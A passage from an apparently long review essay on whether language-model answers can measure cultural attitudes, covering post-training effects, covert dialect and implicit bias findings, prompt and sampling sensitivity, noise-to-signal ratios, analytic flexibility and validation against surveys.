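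Whether post-training helps or harms also depends on how the researcher asks. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested three pairs of models on 59 Pew questions about economics. The models first answered as individual Americans, then estimated the percentages directly. The table gives the average error in steps along a four-option scale.

| Model pair | Simulated people, base | Simulated people, post-trained | Direct estimate, base | Direct estimate, post-trained |
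|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

Two of the three post-trained models simulated people less accurately than spreading the answers evenly over the four options, which would give an error of 0.582. Their answers varied much less than the base models', even though Grief-Albert and colleagues had raised the randomness of the sampling. These models also made differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans about twice as large as in the human data. The base models shrank those differences to about 70% of their real size, but they were better at showing which groups disagree most.

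Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model simulates an assistant playing a person, so every respondent resembles the assistant. They also offer the simpler explanation that post-training narrows a model's output in general. The assistant is better suited to direct estimates, because a helpful assistant answers a factual question as accurately as it can.

### The preference for Japan

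*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) reports a pattern that would be surprising if post-training only moved models towards their raters' opinions, because one would then expect it to favour the raters' own countries. The researchers wrote 1,320 questions such as "What values shape family life?", translated them into 24 languages, and told eight models to choose a place and answer briefly. Another model then identified the places in each answer.

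The models mostly chose countries where the language of the question is official. When they chose other countries, five of the eight models named Japan most often, two named the United States most often, and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the two equally often. In English, the models mentioned Japan about 27 times per 100 answers. The preference for Japan was weaker for some subjects, and Japan fell to third or fourth place for politics and history.

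To find the source of the pattern, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of eight other models, using only English. They scored how evenly the answers were spread over countries, from 0 (a single country) to 1 (a perfectly even spread). Post-training lowered this score for seven of the eight models, for example from 0.81 to 0.63 for Mistral-7B, and raised it slightly for Gemma-2-9B. For six of the eight, the answers included more countries after post-training, but most of these appeared rarely, while Japan and the United States accounted for a larger share.

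The researchers also tested four models in the open OLMo family partway through post-training, after training on example answers but before the later steps. Most of the concentration had already appeared by then. In OLMo-2-7B, the score had fallen from 0.84 to 0.63 by this stage and ended at 0.64. Human ratings therefore can't be the main cause in these models. The example answers are the likelier source, although nobody has traced the preference to particular examples.

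A model that often answers questions about family life with Japanese examples isn't reproducing the balance of its corpus, though choosing Japan as an example doesn't mean that it expresses Japanese values. A researcher who found that models admire Japan might attribute that admiration to the world's writers when it came from a small set of training examples.

### Overt and covert stereotypes

Post-training may change what a model states openly without changing its other associations. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* by leaving race out of the prompt. They gave models texts in African American English or standard American English, some with matched meanings, and asked what the writer was like. They compared the adjectives the models favoured with those Americans associated with African Americans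 in studies between 1933 and 2012.

The models' associations with the dialect were closest to the human stereotypes recorded in 1933, and the resemblance weakened with each later study. "Ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid" were among the strongest associations both for people in 1933 and for three families of older models. When Hofmann and colleagues asked the models openly about African Americans, the answers were much more positive and most resembled the human stereotypes from 2012, though the resemblance was rarely stronger than chance. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models trained on human feedback, the adjectives most strongly associated with African Americans were all positive when the question was open, while those most strongly associated with the dialect were all negative.

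Hofmann and colleagues call the models' covert stereotypes more negative than any that researchers have recorded from people, but those people answered openly about a racial group, while the models judged anonymous writers by their dialect. Other experiments have found that Americans today judge speakers of African American English as more criminal and less educated. The models might therefore resemble present-day Americans taking a similar test, rather than Americans of the 1930s.

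Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, used word lists instead of dialects. They gave a model a mixed list of words, for example about careers and family, and told it to write one of two names, such as "Ben" or "Julia", after each:

bias = share of career words given to Ben + share of family words given to Julia − 1

If Ben gets 8 of 10 career words and Julia gets 9 of 10 family words, the score is 0.7. A random division gives about 0, and the opposite stereotype gives a negative score. Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes and found the stereotypical pairing in most cases, although the models showed little bias when asked directly.

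Later studies found the same gap. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026), seven models showed no bias when asked openly, but in the pairing test they mostly matched negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender", in both English and Spanish.

One explanation is that these tests recover associations from the corpus that post-training has only hidden. If so, the tests could be more useful than direct questions for studying a culture. Many of the associations match those that Caliskan and colleagues found in word embeddings, which get no post-training. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and deliberately noisy text, and showed that the stereotypes they found were not a general reaction to dialects or misspellings.

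Another explanation is that the test itself produces much of the score. Given career words, family words, a man's name and a woman's name, a model may infer that the task is to sort by stereotype. The format can also turn a weak association into a large score, since a model that always picks the likelier name will match every career word to the man's name even if that name is only slightly likelier.

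The follow-up studies don't settle the matter. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* found an average score of 0.47 for DeepSeek-Chat and 0.22 for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B on medical topics. Larger models may have learned more stereotypes, but they are probably also better at working out what a puzzle requires. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some scores fall when a model reasons before answering. This would be unexpected if the score measured only fixed associations from the corpus, though reasoning could also allow the effects of post-training to suppress those associations. In an example from *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT pointed out the bias in its own pairings as soon as the user asked, "Could you be wrong?"

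The dialect prompts never mention race or give a pair of groups to sort, so their results are harder to explain as a guess about the task. This makes them better evidence that racist associations from the corpus survive post-training. Neither test shows how many people hold those associations. Researchers could test whether a covert score tracks the corpus by training copies of a model on texts that differ in one stereotype, giving all the copies the same post-training, and comparing their scores.

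### Differences between models and languages

If the values a model expresses reflected a culture's values, a new version from the same company should express similar ones, because the culture hardly changes between releases. In July 2026, *Claude’s values across models and languages* compared three Anthropic models in 309,815 conversations about subjective matters, such as whether to take a new job. The conversations were in 20 languages, with about 5,000 for each combination of model and language.

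A Claude model marked which of 339 values appeared in each conversation, and the researchers reduced these to four axes: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigour, depth versus brevity, and candour versus execution. They adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. On the first axis, Opus 4.7 was 0.24 standard deviations towards caution, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, was 0.09 towards deference. If each model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Opus 4.6 conversation about 59% of the time. Sonnet 4.6 was the warmest of the three models.

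The values Claude expressed also varied by language. It expressed most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most rigour in English and Russian, so a person asking about a business plan in Hindi might get a more encouraging answer than someone asking in Russian. This could reflect how Hindi speakers talk to one another, or training towards the intended values may work less well in languages with less text. Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences.

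The four axes capture only about 15% of the variation in expressed values, and models differ much less from one another than conversations do. The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that the labels came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under study. The values are mostly about how to treat a user, so the results don't show that the models disagree about social questions such as divorce. But they do show that measured values can change from one release to the next even when the people whose writing the model learned from haven't changed. If one version of a chatbot seems more cautious than the last, a researcher should suspect the training before concluding that society has become more cautious.

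### Are base models the better instrument?

In *The Third Ambition*, Neuman and Coleman (2026) argue that post-training hinders social science. In their view, a base model is the closest available thing to unfiltered cultural data, while a heavily post-trained model may present an institution's idealised morality as a consensus. Social scientists study prejudice, taboos and moral conflict, which developers try hardest to suppress.

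The comparisons partly support this argument. Base models produced more realistic variation in answers to the economic questions, and they reproduced the harsher view of Republicans that real Americans express. But they were too negative about both parties, and the people they simulated for the economic questions were less accurate overall than the best direct estimates. The best base model had an error of 0.415 when it simulated people, while the post-trained version of Olmo-3-32B had an error of 0.347 when it estimated the percentages. The error for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.267. A researcher who only wants to know what share of Kenyans disapprove of divorce should probably ask a good chatbot for the figure. A base model looks more promising for producing a varied set of individual answers, though these tests covered only Americans.

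Base models are hard to use because they continue a text instead of following instructions. Given a list of instructions, a base model may add more instructions. Five of the six base models that Lyman and colleagues tested gave the four words describing a party and then kept writing, and the sixth usually gave only one word. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, the post-trained version of DeepSeek's V3 scored 40.5% and the base version scored 2.7%, although differences in prompts and output limits may explain part of the gap.

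The wording of the prompt also affects what kind of text a base model produces. A sentence about divorce in Kenya might continue as a sermon, a law report or a forum argument, each with different values. The researcher has to choose which kind of text to prompt for and defend the choice. Post-trained models are not necessarily steadier. Lyman and colleagues cite earlier work that found them less consistent than base models, especially on controversial subjects.

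As a compromise, Neuman and Coleman recommend models that have learned to follow instructions but have had little training on values. The OLMo results are a reason for caution, because the concentration on a few countries appeared when those models learned from example answers, and the recommended models would also go through that stage. The examples may carry cultural preferences even if nobody chose them for their values.

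Researchers can seldom study the base versions of the strongest models, because developers don't release them. Grief-Albert and colleagues therefore could not test whether their results hold for leading systems. Post-training also influences recent base models, because their training data contains text that earlier chatbots wrote. Researchers can still ask both versions of an open model the same questions about Kenya and see how far post-training moves the answers. But another developer's post-training may move them differently, as the contrast between OpenAI and AI21 showed.

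## How much of the answer comes from the prompt and the sampling?

After choosing a model, a researcher must decide how to ask it about divorce. Each of the choices below can change the model's answer even though Kenyan attitudes to divorce have stayed the same.

| Choice | Examples for the divorce question |
|---|---|
| Order of the options | "Acceptable" first, or "unacceptable" first |
| Labels | Letters, numbers, or the full text of each option |
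| Wording | "What is your view of divorce?", or "What are your thoughts on divorce?" |
| Tone | A neutral request, or "be direct and decisive" |
| Freedom to answer | A forced choice, a choice with a neutral option, or free text |
| Reasoning | The answer alone, or an explanation and then the answer |
| Context | A new conversation for each question, or the whole questionnaire in one |
| Sampling | The likeliest answer every time, or random draws |

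### The order of the options

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from a United States census survey to 43 models. The questions covered facts such as sex, health insurance and recent childbirth, for which the census has answers from about 3.2 million people. To find out how much the models favoured whichever option had the letter A, they tried the options in different orders and averaged the results:

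A-bias = average probability of choosing A − 1/k

Here k is the number of options. On a question with two options, a model that always picks A scores 0.5, and one unaffected by the letters scores 0. Every model was substantially biased, most strongly those with a few billion parameters or fewer. Reversing the order of "male" and "female" could make GPT-2 seem to represent a mostly female population instead of a mostly male one.

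Pollsters correct for order effects in people by shuffling the options and averaging the answers. This also removes order bias from a model's answers, but the average may contain no information about the culture. Suppose a model picks A 70% of the time whatever A stands for. Its answers will show 70% disapproval of divorce when "unacceptable" is option A and 30% when it is option B. The average will be 50% whatever Kenyans think. Similarly, after averaging, the base models' answers were spread almost evenly over the options on every question. Post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question, but GPT-4's were closer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

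This complicates claims about which groups a model resembles. If 50% of people in towns and 90% in the countryside disapprove of divorce, a model that answers at random will match the towns perfectly. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in opinion surveys, including the one that Santurkar and colleagues had used. All nine models in Santurkar and colleagues' study represented Americans over 65 poorly, and that age group's answers are the furthest from an even spread. The poor match may therefore be due less to whose writing or ratings shaped the models than to how much older Americans agree with one another. Three post-trained Llama models didn't fit the pattern before the averaging, so this explanation is incomplete.

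*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) compares option order with other changes to the prompt. It tests four model families on factual questions and on questions about opinions or values, some of them from the World Values Survey. The models answered without random sampling, so only the prompt could change an answer. The score for each question is the share of its versions on which the model gave its most common answer.

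| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels of the options | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

With four options, a model that always picked the first one would score 0.25 if each answer came first equally often, so a score of 0.328 is not much better. A researcher who tests only a few paraphrases could therefore conclude that her results are robust even though they depend heavily on the order of the options.

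### Wording, tone and forced answers

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 statements and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 papers that had given it to language models, and in ten of them the prompt pushed the model to choose one of the four answers. They also tested ten models without such a push. The two versions of GPT-4 never chose an answer, and even the most compliant model failed to choose about a quarter of the time. Of 100 such replies they examined, 63 contained arguments for both sides and only 6 were refusals. A researcher who forces a choice may record an opinion that the model would not otherwise have expressed.

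Small changes in wording also mattered. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Over ten near-identical wordings, it gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral-7B did so on 14. Both models always stayed in the left-wing, libertarian quarter of the chart, but their positions within it moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, so the exact positions meant little.

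Röttger and colleagues then had the two models take a clear stance in free text, for example in a blog post. On about a third of the statements, the models mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text. None of the changes went the other way, which suggests that the multiple-choice format encouraged agreement.

Adding a neutral option can change the result completely. Earlier research had forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison for 11 countries. GPT-4o again preferred some countries to others on a four-point scale, but on a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose that answer every time. The neutral answer might be a polite way to avoid the question, so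 neither format alone can show which associations the model has learned.

The answer format can change how simulated answers are distributed without making them more accurate. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, compared two numerical formats for simulated respondents. Their answers piled up on a few values when they had to choose a multiple of 10 from 0 to 100, and were spread more smoothly when they could give any number in that range. The average was too low in both cases.

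Nguyen and Ahmad asked the ten questions behind the cultural map in neutral, friendly and combative tones. Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the map. That is about as far as GPT-4o's ordinary answers lay from the average country in the study by Tao and colleagues. Qwen2.5-3B moved by no more than 0.11 units.

Llama 3.1-8B refused to rate homosexuality or abortion under any of 30 prompts, and AceGPT, a model trained for Arabic speakers, never rated national pride, so Nguyen and Ahmad could not place either model on the map. Countries differ greatly on such questions, so dropping them removes much of what a researcher wants to compare. Rewording them can cause other problems. To get answers from AceGPT, Nguyen and Ahmad had at first asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is in one's life. The reworded question was the least reliable of the ten across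 all the models, and it rose to sixth when they restored the original wording.

Many changes in answer are small, however. *The Generation Gap* (2024) used eight prompts for each of 249 questions from the World Values Survey. The answers were inconsistent on 56.3% of the questions, but on 95.5% of the questions, more than half of the answers fell on one option or the options next to it. These changes matter less to a researcher who needs only a rough position on a ten-point scale than to one who wants to rank countries with similar scores.

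### Reasoning and sampling

When a researcher samples answers at random, she usually also sets a temperature, T, which controls how random the draws are:

new probability ∝ old probability^(1/T)

At a temperature of 1, the model samples answers according to its own probabilities. If those are 70% for "unacceptable" and 30% for "acceptable", a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "unacceptable" to 84%, and a temperature of 1.5 lowers it to 64%. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the likelier answer approaches 100%. Facts about Kenya don't determine which temperature is right.

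Libovický measured how much such choices matter. He put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1. He then compared the model's average answers with a country's:

distance = average over all questions of (model's average answer − country's average answer)²

The square root of this distance gives the typical gap on one question. The last column of the table converts this gap to points on a ten-point scale.

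| Comparison | Distance | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| United States and United Kingdom | 0.009 | 0.9 points |
| Mistral and United States, random sampling | 0.022 | 1.3 points |
| Germany and Iran | 0.069 | 2.4 points |
| Mistral and United States, likeliest continuation | 0.188 | 3.9 points |

Both Mistral rows come from the same model and questions, and both prompts asked for reasoning before the answer. With random sampling, Mistral was about as close to Americans as some Western countries are to each other. With greedy decoding, which picks the most likely next token at each step, it was much further from Americans than Germans are from Iranians.

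Suppose Kenyans rate divorce 3 out of 10 on average, and a model assigns a 40% probability to the answer 1, 30% to 4 and 30% to 5. Greedy decoding returns 1 every time, while random draws average 3.1, which is almost exactly right. But averaging can also make a poor model look more accurate than it is, because it pulls the result towards the middle of the scale, where many national averages lie. A model that picked numbers at random would average 5.5 and could look better than one that always gave the same wrong answer.

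For Mistral, the effect of reasoning depended on the sampling method. When the model gave only a number, its distance from the United States was 0.041 with random sampling and 0.094 with greedy decoding. Reasoning reduced the distance with random sampling but increased it with greedy decoding. For EuroLLM, reasoning increased the distance even with random sampling, from 0.059 to 0.125.

Khan and colleagues found similarly uneven effects in a less direct test, where models judged pairs of cover letters that expressed opposite values, such as long-term and short-term thinking. Asking the models for reasons first moved the ratings by 0.77 on the study's measure for long-term versus short-term thinking, but by only 0.015 for attitudes to hierarchy.

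The number of runs also matters. In Libovický's tests, the distance stabilized after about 100 runs, whereas most earlier studies used 1 to 10.

### Do the answers fit together?

Barrie and Cerina found that simulated respondents misrepresent which attitudes go together. Comparing averages can't reveal this, so Libovický also compared correlations. For every pair of questions, he calculated how strongly the answers were correlated across survey respondents, then did the same for the model, treating each conversation as one respondent. He combined the differences between the two sets of correlations into a single distance. This distance between human populations ranged from 0.64 for China and Iran to 0.95 for the United States and Iran.

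Mistral with reasoning and random sampling best matched the average American answers, but it was 1.62 from the United States on the correlations. LLaMA 3 with the same settings matched the averages less well, at 0.059, but was closer on the correlations, at 1.29. No combination of model and settings came within the human range.

Mistral's correlations were also too strong overall. Its simulated respondents were more consistent than real people, as if everyone who opposed divorce also held every other traditional view. Part of the cause may be that Libovický asked all the questions in one conversation, so the model's earlier answers were part of the prompt for later ones. A model that continues a text plausibly will tend to keep its character consistent. Asking each question in a new conversation would avoid this, but then no respondent would answer more than one question and there would be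 nothing to correlate.

### The noise-to-signal ratio

Nguyen and Ahmad tried to combine these sources of instability in one number for each model and question:

noise-to-signal ratio = (seed noise + prompt noise) / spread between models

Seed noise is the standard deviation of a model's answers across ten runs of the same prompt, each with a different random seed (the number that starts the random draws). Prompt noise is the standard deviation across 30 versions of the prompt, which combine ten descriptions of the respondent with the three tones. The spread is the standard deviation of the twelve models' average answers. When the ratio of noise to spread is above 1, a model's answers to a question vary more than the models differ from one another. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 model-question pairs with usable answers. The highest ratio was 5.56, for AceGPT on abortion.

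Adding the two noises overstates their combined size if they are independent, because independent errors partly cancel out. Suppose seed noise is 0.5, prompt noise is 0.8 and the spread is 1.2:

added: (0.5 + 0.8) / 1.2 = 1.08

combined as independent errors: √(0.5² + 0.8²) / 1.2 = 0.79

The same measurements are above the threshold when the noises are added and well below it when they are combined as independent errors. Nguyen and Ahmad chose addition as a cautious upper limit, so a ratio just above 1 doesn't prove that the noise exceeds the signal. A ratio above about 1.41 stays above 1 with either method. Combining the published noises as independent errors leaves about 37 of the 49 pairs above 1, so adding them explains only a minority of the failures. The ratio also applies to a single answer, and an average over many prompts and seeds is less noisy.

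For anyone studying a population, the denominator is a bigger problem, because it measures the spread between models, not between countries. Suppose a model's answers about divorce vary by 0.3 points, real countries differ by 3 points, and the twelve models differ by only 0.2. The ratio is 0.3/0.2, or 1.5, even though the noise is only a tenth of the difference between countries.

A model can also change its answer often and still have a low ratio. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its rating of homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings, but its ratio was only 0.57 because the models disagreed widely on that question. A low ratio shows that a researcher can tell the models apart, but it isn't enough to show that she can distinguish between countries such as Kenya and Sweden.

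Khan and colleagues used a more suitable benchmark, the differences between people in 15 countries. They compared these differences with changes in five leading models' answers to 180 survey questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the national answers had a standard deviation of 0.114. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often moved a model's answers by more than that.

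### Other questions and other countries

Even a stable result may not carry over to other questions. Khan and colleagues tested this with six cultural dimensions from the psychologist Geert Hofstede, which include individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. They had models answer for 65 countries, grouped the countries by all six dimensions, and tried to recover those groups from fewer dimensions. Groups based on only one or two dimensions matched the original groups little better than chance.

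The same was true of the human data, so the problem is not specific to language models. Countries that resemble each other in one respect often differ in others. The experiment is a weak test of the models, because each of the five answered for a different set of 13 countries, and some of the groups may reflect which model gave the answers. But the result is a good reason not to assume that a model that matches Kenyan views on trust or national pride also matches them on divorce.

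Khan and colleagues also told the models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries. The average distance between models and people was 6.14 times the average distance between the people of different countries. With prompts that software had optimised on real survey answers, it was still 1.94 times. By this measure, another country's survey would have been a better estimate of Nigerian opinion than the answers of a model told to respond as a Nigerian.

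The comparison probably exaggerates the failure, because national averages tend to lie between the answer options, while a model without random sampling has to pick one of them. The result also conflicts with Tao and colleagues' finding that naming a country brought GPT-4o closer to most countries' real positions. The two studies used different questions and measures of distance, and their disagreement shows how much such choices matter.

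### An analyst's freedom of choice

*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate* (Cummins, 2025) counted the reasonable ways a researcher could run one small study. The researcher could choose from nine models. Four had two settings for reasoning effort and five could be run at four temperatures, which makes 28 combinations of model and setting. Three amounts of personal information and three ways of grouping the questions brought the total to 252.

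The study used data from 85 real people who had rated their feelings towards Black and White Americans and answered questions about whether people get what they deserve. The correlation between the two scales was 0.26 among them, but ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across the simulated versions. The most accurate version used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 and gave 0.24, but raising the temperature to 1.5 changed the result to −0.18. Randomness can't explain most of this range, because the versions with a temperature of 0 covered all of it.

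The human figure is itself uncertain because the sample has only 85 people. When Cummins split the sample in half, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. A simulated correlation typically differed from the human one by 0.26, so the average simulation was about as accurate as a survey of 40 people. But unlike a survey, a badly set-up simulation doesn't become more accurate with more respondents.

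Cummins then repeated part of the study by Argyle and colleagues in which GPT-3 had predicted a person's answer to one question from their answers to the others. In the original study, the pattern of associations between the simulated answers had a correlation of 0.72 with the pattern in the human answers. Cummins tried 66 versions with newer models, and 13 failed to produce enough usable answers, partly because the models refused to guess a person's gender, age or race. Among the other 53, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

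No version was best at everything. GPT-3.5 with full personal information and a temperature of 1.5 did best in the second study, but in the first it did worse than almost three-quarters of the versions. In the first study, the versions that ranked people more accurately on belief in a just world also tended to estimate the correlation between the two scales less accurately. A researcher therefore can't safely copy the settings of a successful study. And if she tries many settings and reports the one that gives the most plausible view of Kenya, her own expectations will have shaped the result.

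### Do people show the same effects?

People are also sensitive to the form of a question. They tend to agree with statements, to favour options near the top of a written list, and to answer differently when a question uses "forbid" instead of "not allow". If models reacted in the same ways, their sensitivity to prompts could be a sign that they imitate people realistically.

*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models for five such effects, using 2,578 pairs of questions. No model matched people on all five. All nine also changed their answers when questions contained typing errors or scrambled letters, which don't change people's answers. Post-trained Llama 2 models reacted less than the base versions to most changes that influence people, but more strongly to typing errors. The largest base version behaved most like people, which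 is another reason to consider base models.

Recent evidence on the order of questions is less clear. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) reports an experiment on affordable housing in which reversing the order of two questions changed the results for all four models. The change in the human results was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But the study did not directly compare the models' change with the human one, so it doesn't establish that the models were more sensitive than people.

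*Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) compared the answers of 1,144 simulated Koreans, based on Google's Gemini, with a national survey of media use. Shuffling the questions reduced the average error from 16.8 to 14.8 percentage points, but the simulation still overestimated the use of generative AI and underestimated the viewing of short videos. Most of the error must therefore have come from something other than the order of the questions.

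### Newer and larger models

Most of the models in these studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Some of the artefacts should matter less in stronger models, since the preference for the letter A was greatest in the smallest ones. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) cites research by Moore and colleagues in which larger models were fairly consistent across paraphrases and translations, although less so on controversial topics. In its own test of ten models, prompts changed the answers, but all ten still leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Broad findings like this seem much more reliable than exact positions.

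However, a model's size and age don't reliably predict how noisy its answers are. GPT-4o had a noise-to-signal ratio above 1 on six of the ten questions, while the far smaller Qwen2.5-3B never did. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2026, exceeded 1 on only one question, but Nguyen and Ahmad could not vary its random seed and recorded its seed noise as zero, so its true ratios may be higher. Cummins found no general advantage for the newer models tested, which included small versions of GPT-5.

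Greater stability would not necessarily mean greater accuracy either, because post-training can narrow a model's answers to a single wrong one.

A better model should still respond to changes in wording that alter a question's meaning. For example, Pew's question about divorce differs in meaning from the World Values Survey's, so a good model would answer them differently.

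## How could such a measurement be validated and corrected?

Nobody can observe a population's attitude to divorce directly, so a researcher can't check a model's score against a known true value. Psychologists had the same problem with anxiety and intelligence. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that a construct such as anxiety gets its meaning from a network of expected relations with other constructs and with observable behaviour. A test of anxiety should give higher scores before an exam than after it, and it should correlate more strongly with other anxiety tests than with vocabulary tests. If an expected relation doesn't appear, something is wrong with the test, the theory or the experiment, and researchers have to find out which.

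Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought this approach to computing in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They pointed out that software often uses stand-ins, such as arrest records, to measure things nobody can observe, such as a person's risk of committing a crime. The software's designers therefore need the same kinds of evidence as psychologists. Nguyen and Ahmad also draw on Cronbach and Meehl, although their noise-to-signal ratio tests only reliability.

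### Tests that a score can fail

For the Kenyan example, the theory suggests at least five tests. A researcher should decide what counts as failure before seeing the results, because almost any pattern can look reasonable afterwards.

| Test | What the researcher does | The score fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | Compares the model's figure with a new survey of Kenyans | A simple guess, such as the last published poll, is closer |
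| Expected correlations | Checks how views of divorce relate to churchgoing and views of abortion | The relations are missing, reversed or much stronger than in people |
| Discrimination between populations | Replaces "Kenya" in the prompt with another country | The answers fit Kenya just as well as before |
| Same meaning across languages | Asks in English and in Swahili | The answers differ in ways that bilingual Kenyans' answers don't |
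| Detection of known change | Estimates opinion in 2013 and in 2025 | The estimates miss the fall in disapproval |

The most common test is how often a model's answers match those of real people, but a model can score fairly well without capturing much about a culture. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) had models answer six World Values Survey questions in the role of real respondents from 12 countries. GPT-4o's answer matched the respondent's in 52.8% of cases. Always choosing the most common answer to each question, regardless of country, would have matched in 52.6%.

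People's own consistency sets a rough upper limit on how accurately a model can predict their answers. *Database Report* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 2,058 Americans that repeated 88 of its questions about two weeks later. People matched their earlier answers with an accuracy of 0.817, compared with 0.748 for the Columbia team's digital twins, though the two figures come from different questions. Even random answers score fairly well on this scale, so its useful range is much narrower than 0 to 1.

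Labels that are mostly accurate can still lead to wrong conclusions about who believes what. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation in which a model's labels were 90% accurate. A regression using those labels gave an estimate that was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when a model's errors are related to the trait under study, for example if it portrays churchgoers as slightly too strict about divorce and everyone else as slightly too lenient.

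Testing the correlations directly can reveal such errors. In Libovický's comparisons, model versions that matched people's average answers better tended to match their pattern of correlations worse. The distances from the averages and from the pattern had a correlation of −0.39.

*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can distinguish between populations. It had models predict how people in a named country had answered the World Values Survey, then replaced the country with another picked at random. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the base version of Llama 3 scored 0.765 with the right country and 0.764 with the wrong one. Almost none of the first score therefore came from information about the country, even though 0.765 might look respectable on its own.

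Tests of whether a question keeps its meaning across languages are rarer. Cao and colleagues repeated part of their work with the Chinese version of the questionnaire and got almost the same accuracy as in English. This shows that the method works in both languages, but a question could still mean something different in each. A stricter test would give both versions to bilingual people and to the model, then check whether switching languages changes the model's answers in the same way as the people's.

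Evidence that language models can track known changes in a culture is mixed. Ziaei cites Kim and Lee, who trained a model on the General Social Survey and had it predict people's opinions on questions left out of that year's survey. Given one person who held an opinion and one who didn't, the model gave the first a higher probability 86% of the time. But the same questions had appeared in other years' surveys, which makes this task easier than detecting a new trend. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of emotions and attitudes that vary over time, in which the correlations between models and people ranged widely. Word embeddings have tracked some changes in the workforce, but the checks against attitude surveys are weaker.

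### Leakage from published surveys

A model can also pass the test of known change by recalling Pew's tables. Researchers call this leakage, which *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes as any feature of a test that gives a model information it should not have. One check is to give the model the start of a distinctive sentence from the source and see whether it completes it word for word. An exact completion is strong evidence that the model has memorised the text, but a failure is only weak evidence against leakage, because the model may remember a percentage without the sentence around it.

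If a model can repeat a survey figure from its training data, that doesn't show that it can answer a question nobody has asked Kenyans, but few studies address this problem. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies that compared models with human participants, and only one of those studies tested the models on new material.

A researcher can choose a model whose entire training corpus is public and search the corpus for the survey, but the strongest models' corpora are rarely public. She can also test a model on answers collected after the cutoff date of its training text. Hullman and colleagues describe a third option, which works even if the model has memorised some of the answers. The researcher lists every question she cares about, picks some at random and puts those to real people. The model's average error on the sampled questions is a fair estimate of its average error on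 the whole list. That estimate applies only to the questions on the list and the population she surveyed.

In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built digital twins of people in the LISS panel, a long-running survey of Dutch households chosen by probability sampling. They built the twins from people's answers before 2023 and tested them on the same people's answers from 2023 onwards. The table shows GPT-5.4's results for 500 people on the panel's regular questionnaires. The last column measures how far the twins' answers to a question were from the human distribution, with 0 for a perfect match.

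| Information about each person | Answers that matched the person's | Distance from the human distribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 0.530 |
| 34 background facts | 50.7% | 0.375 |
| The same, with a summary of earlier answers | 52.1% | 0.338 |
| The same, with the most relevant earlier answers | 53.1% | 0.306 |

Personal information brought the twins' overall distributions much closer to the human ones but improved individual predictions by only about five percentage points. The twins did best on family, politics, values and religion, which is mildly encouraging for questions about divorce. They did worst on questions that divide people and for people who gave unusual answers.

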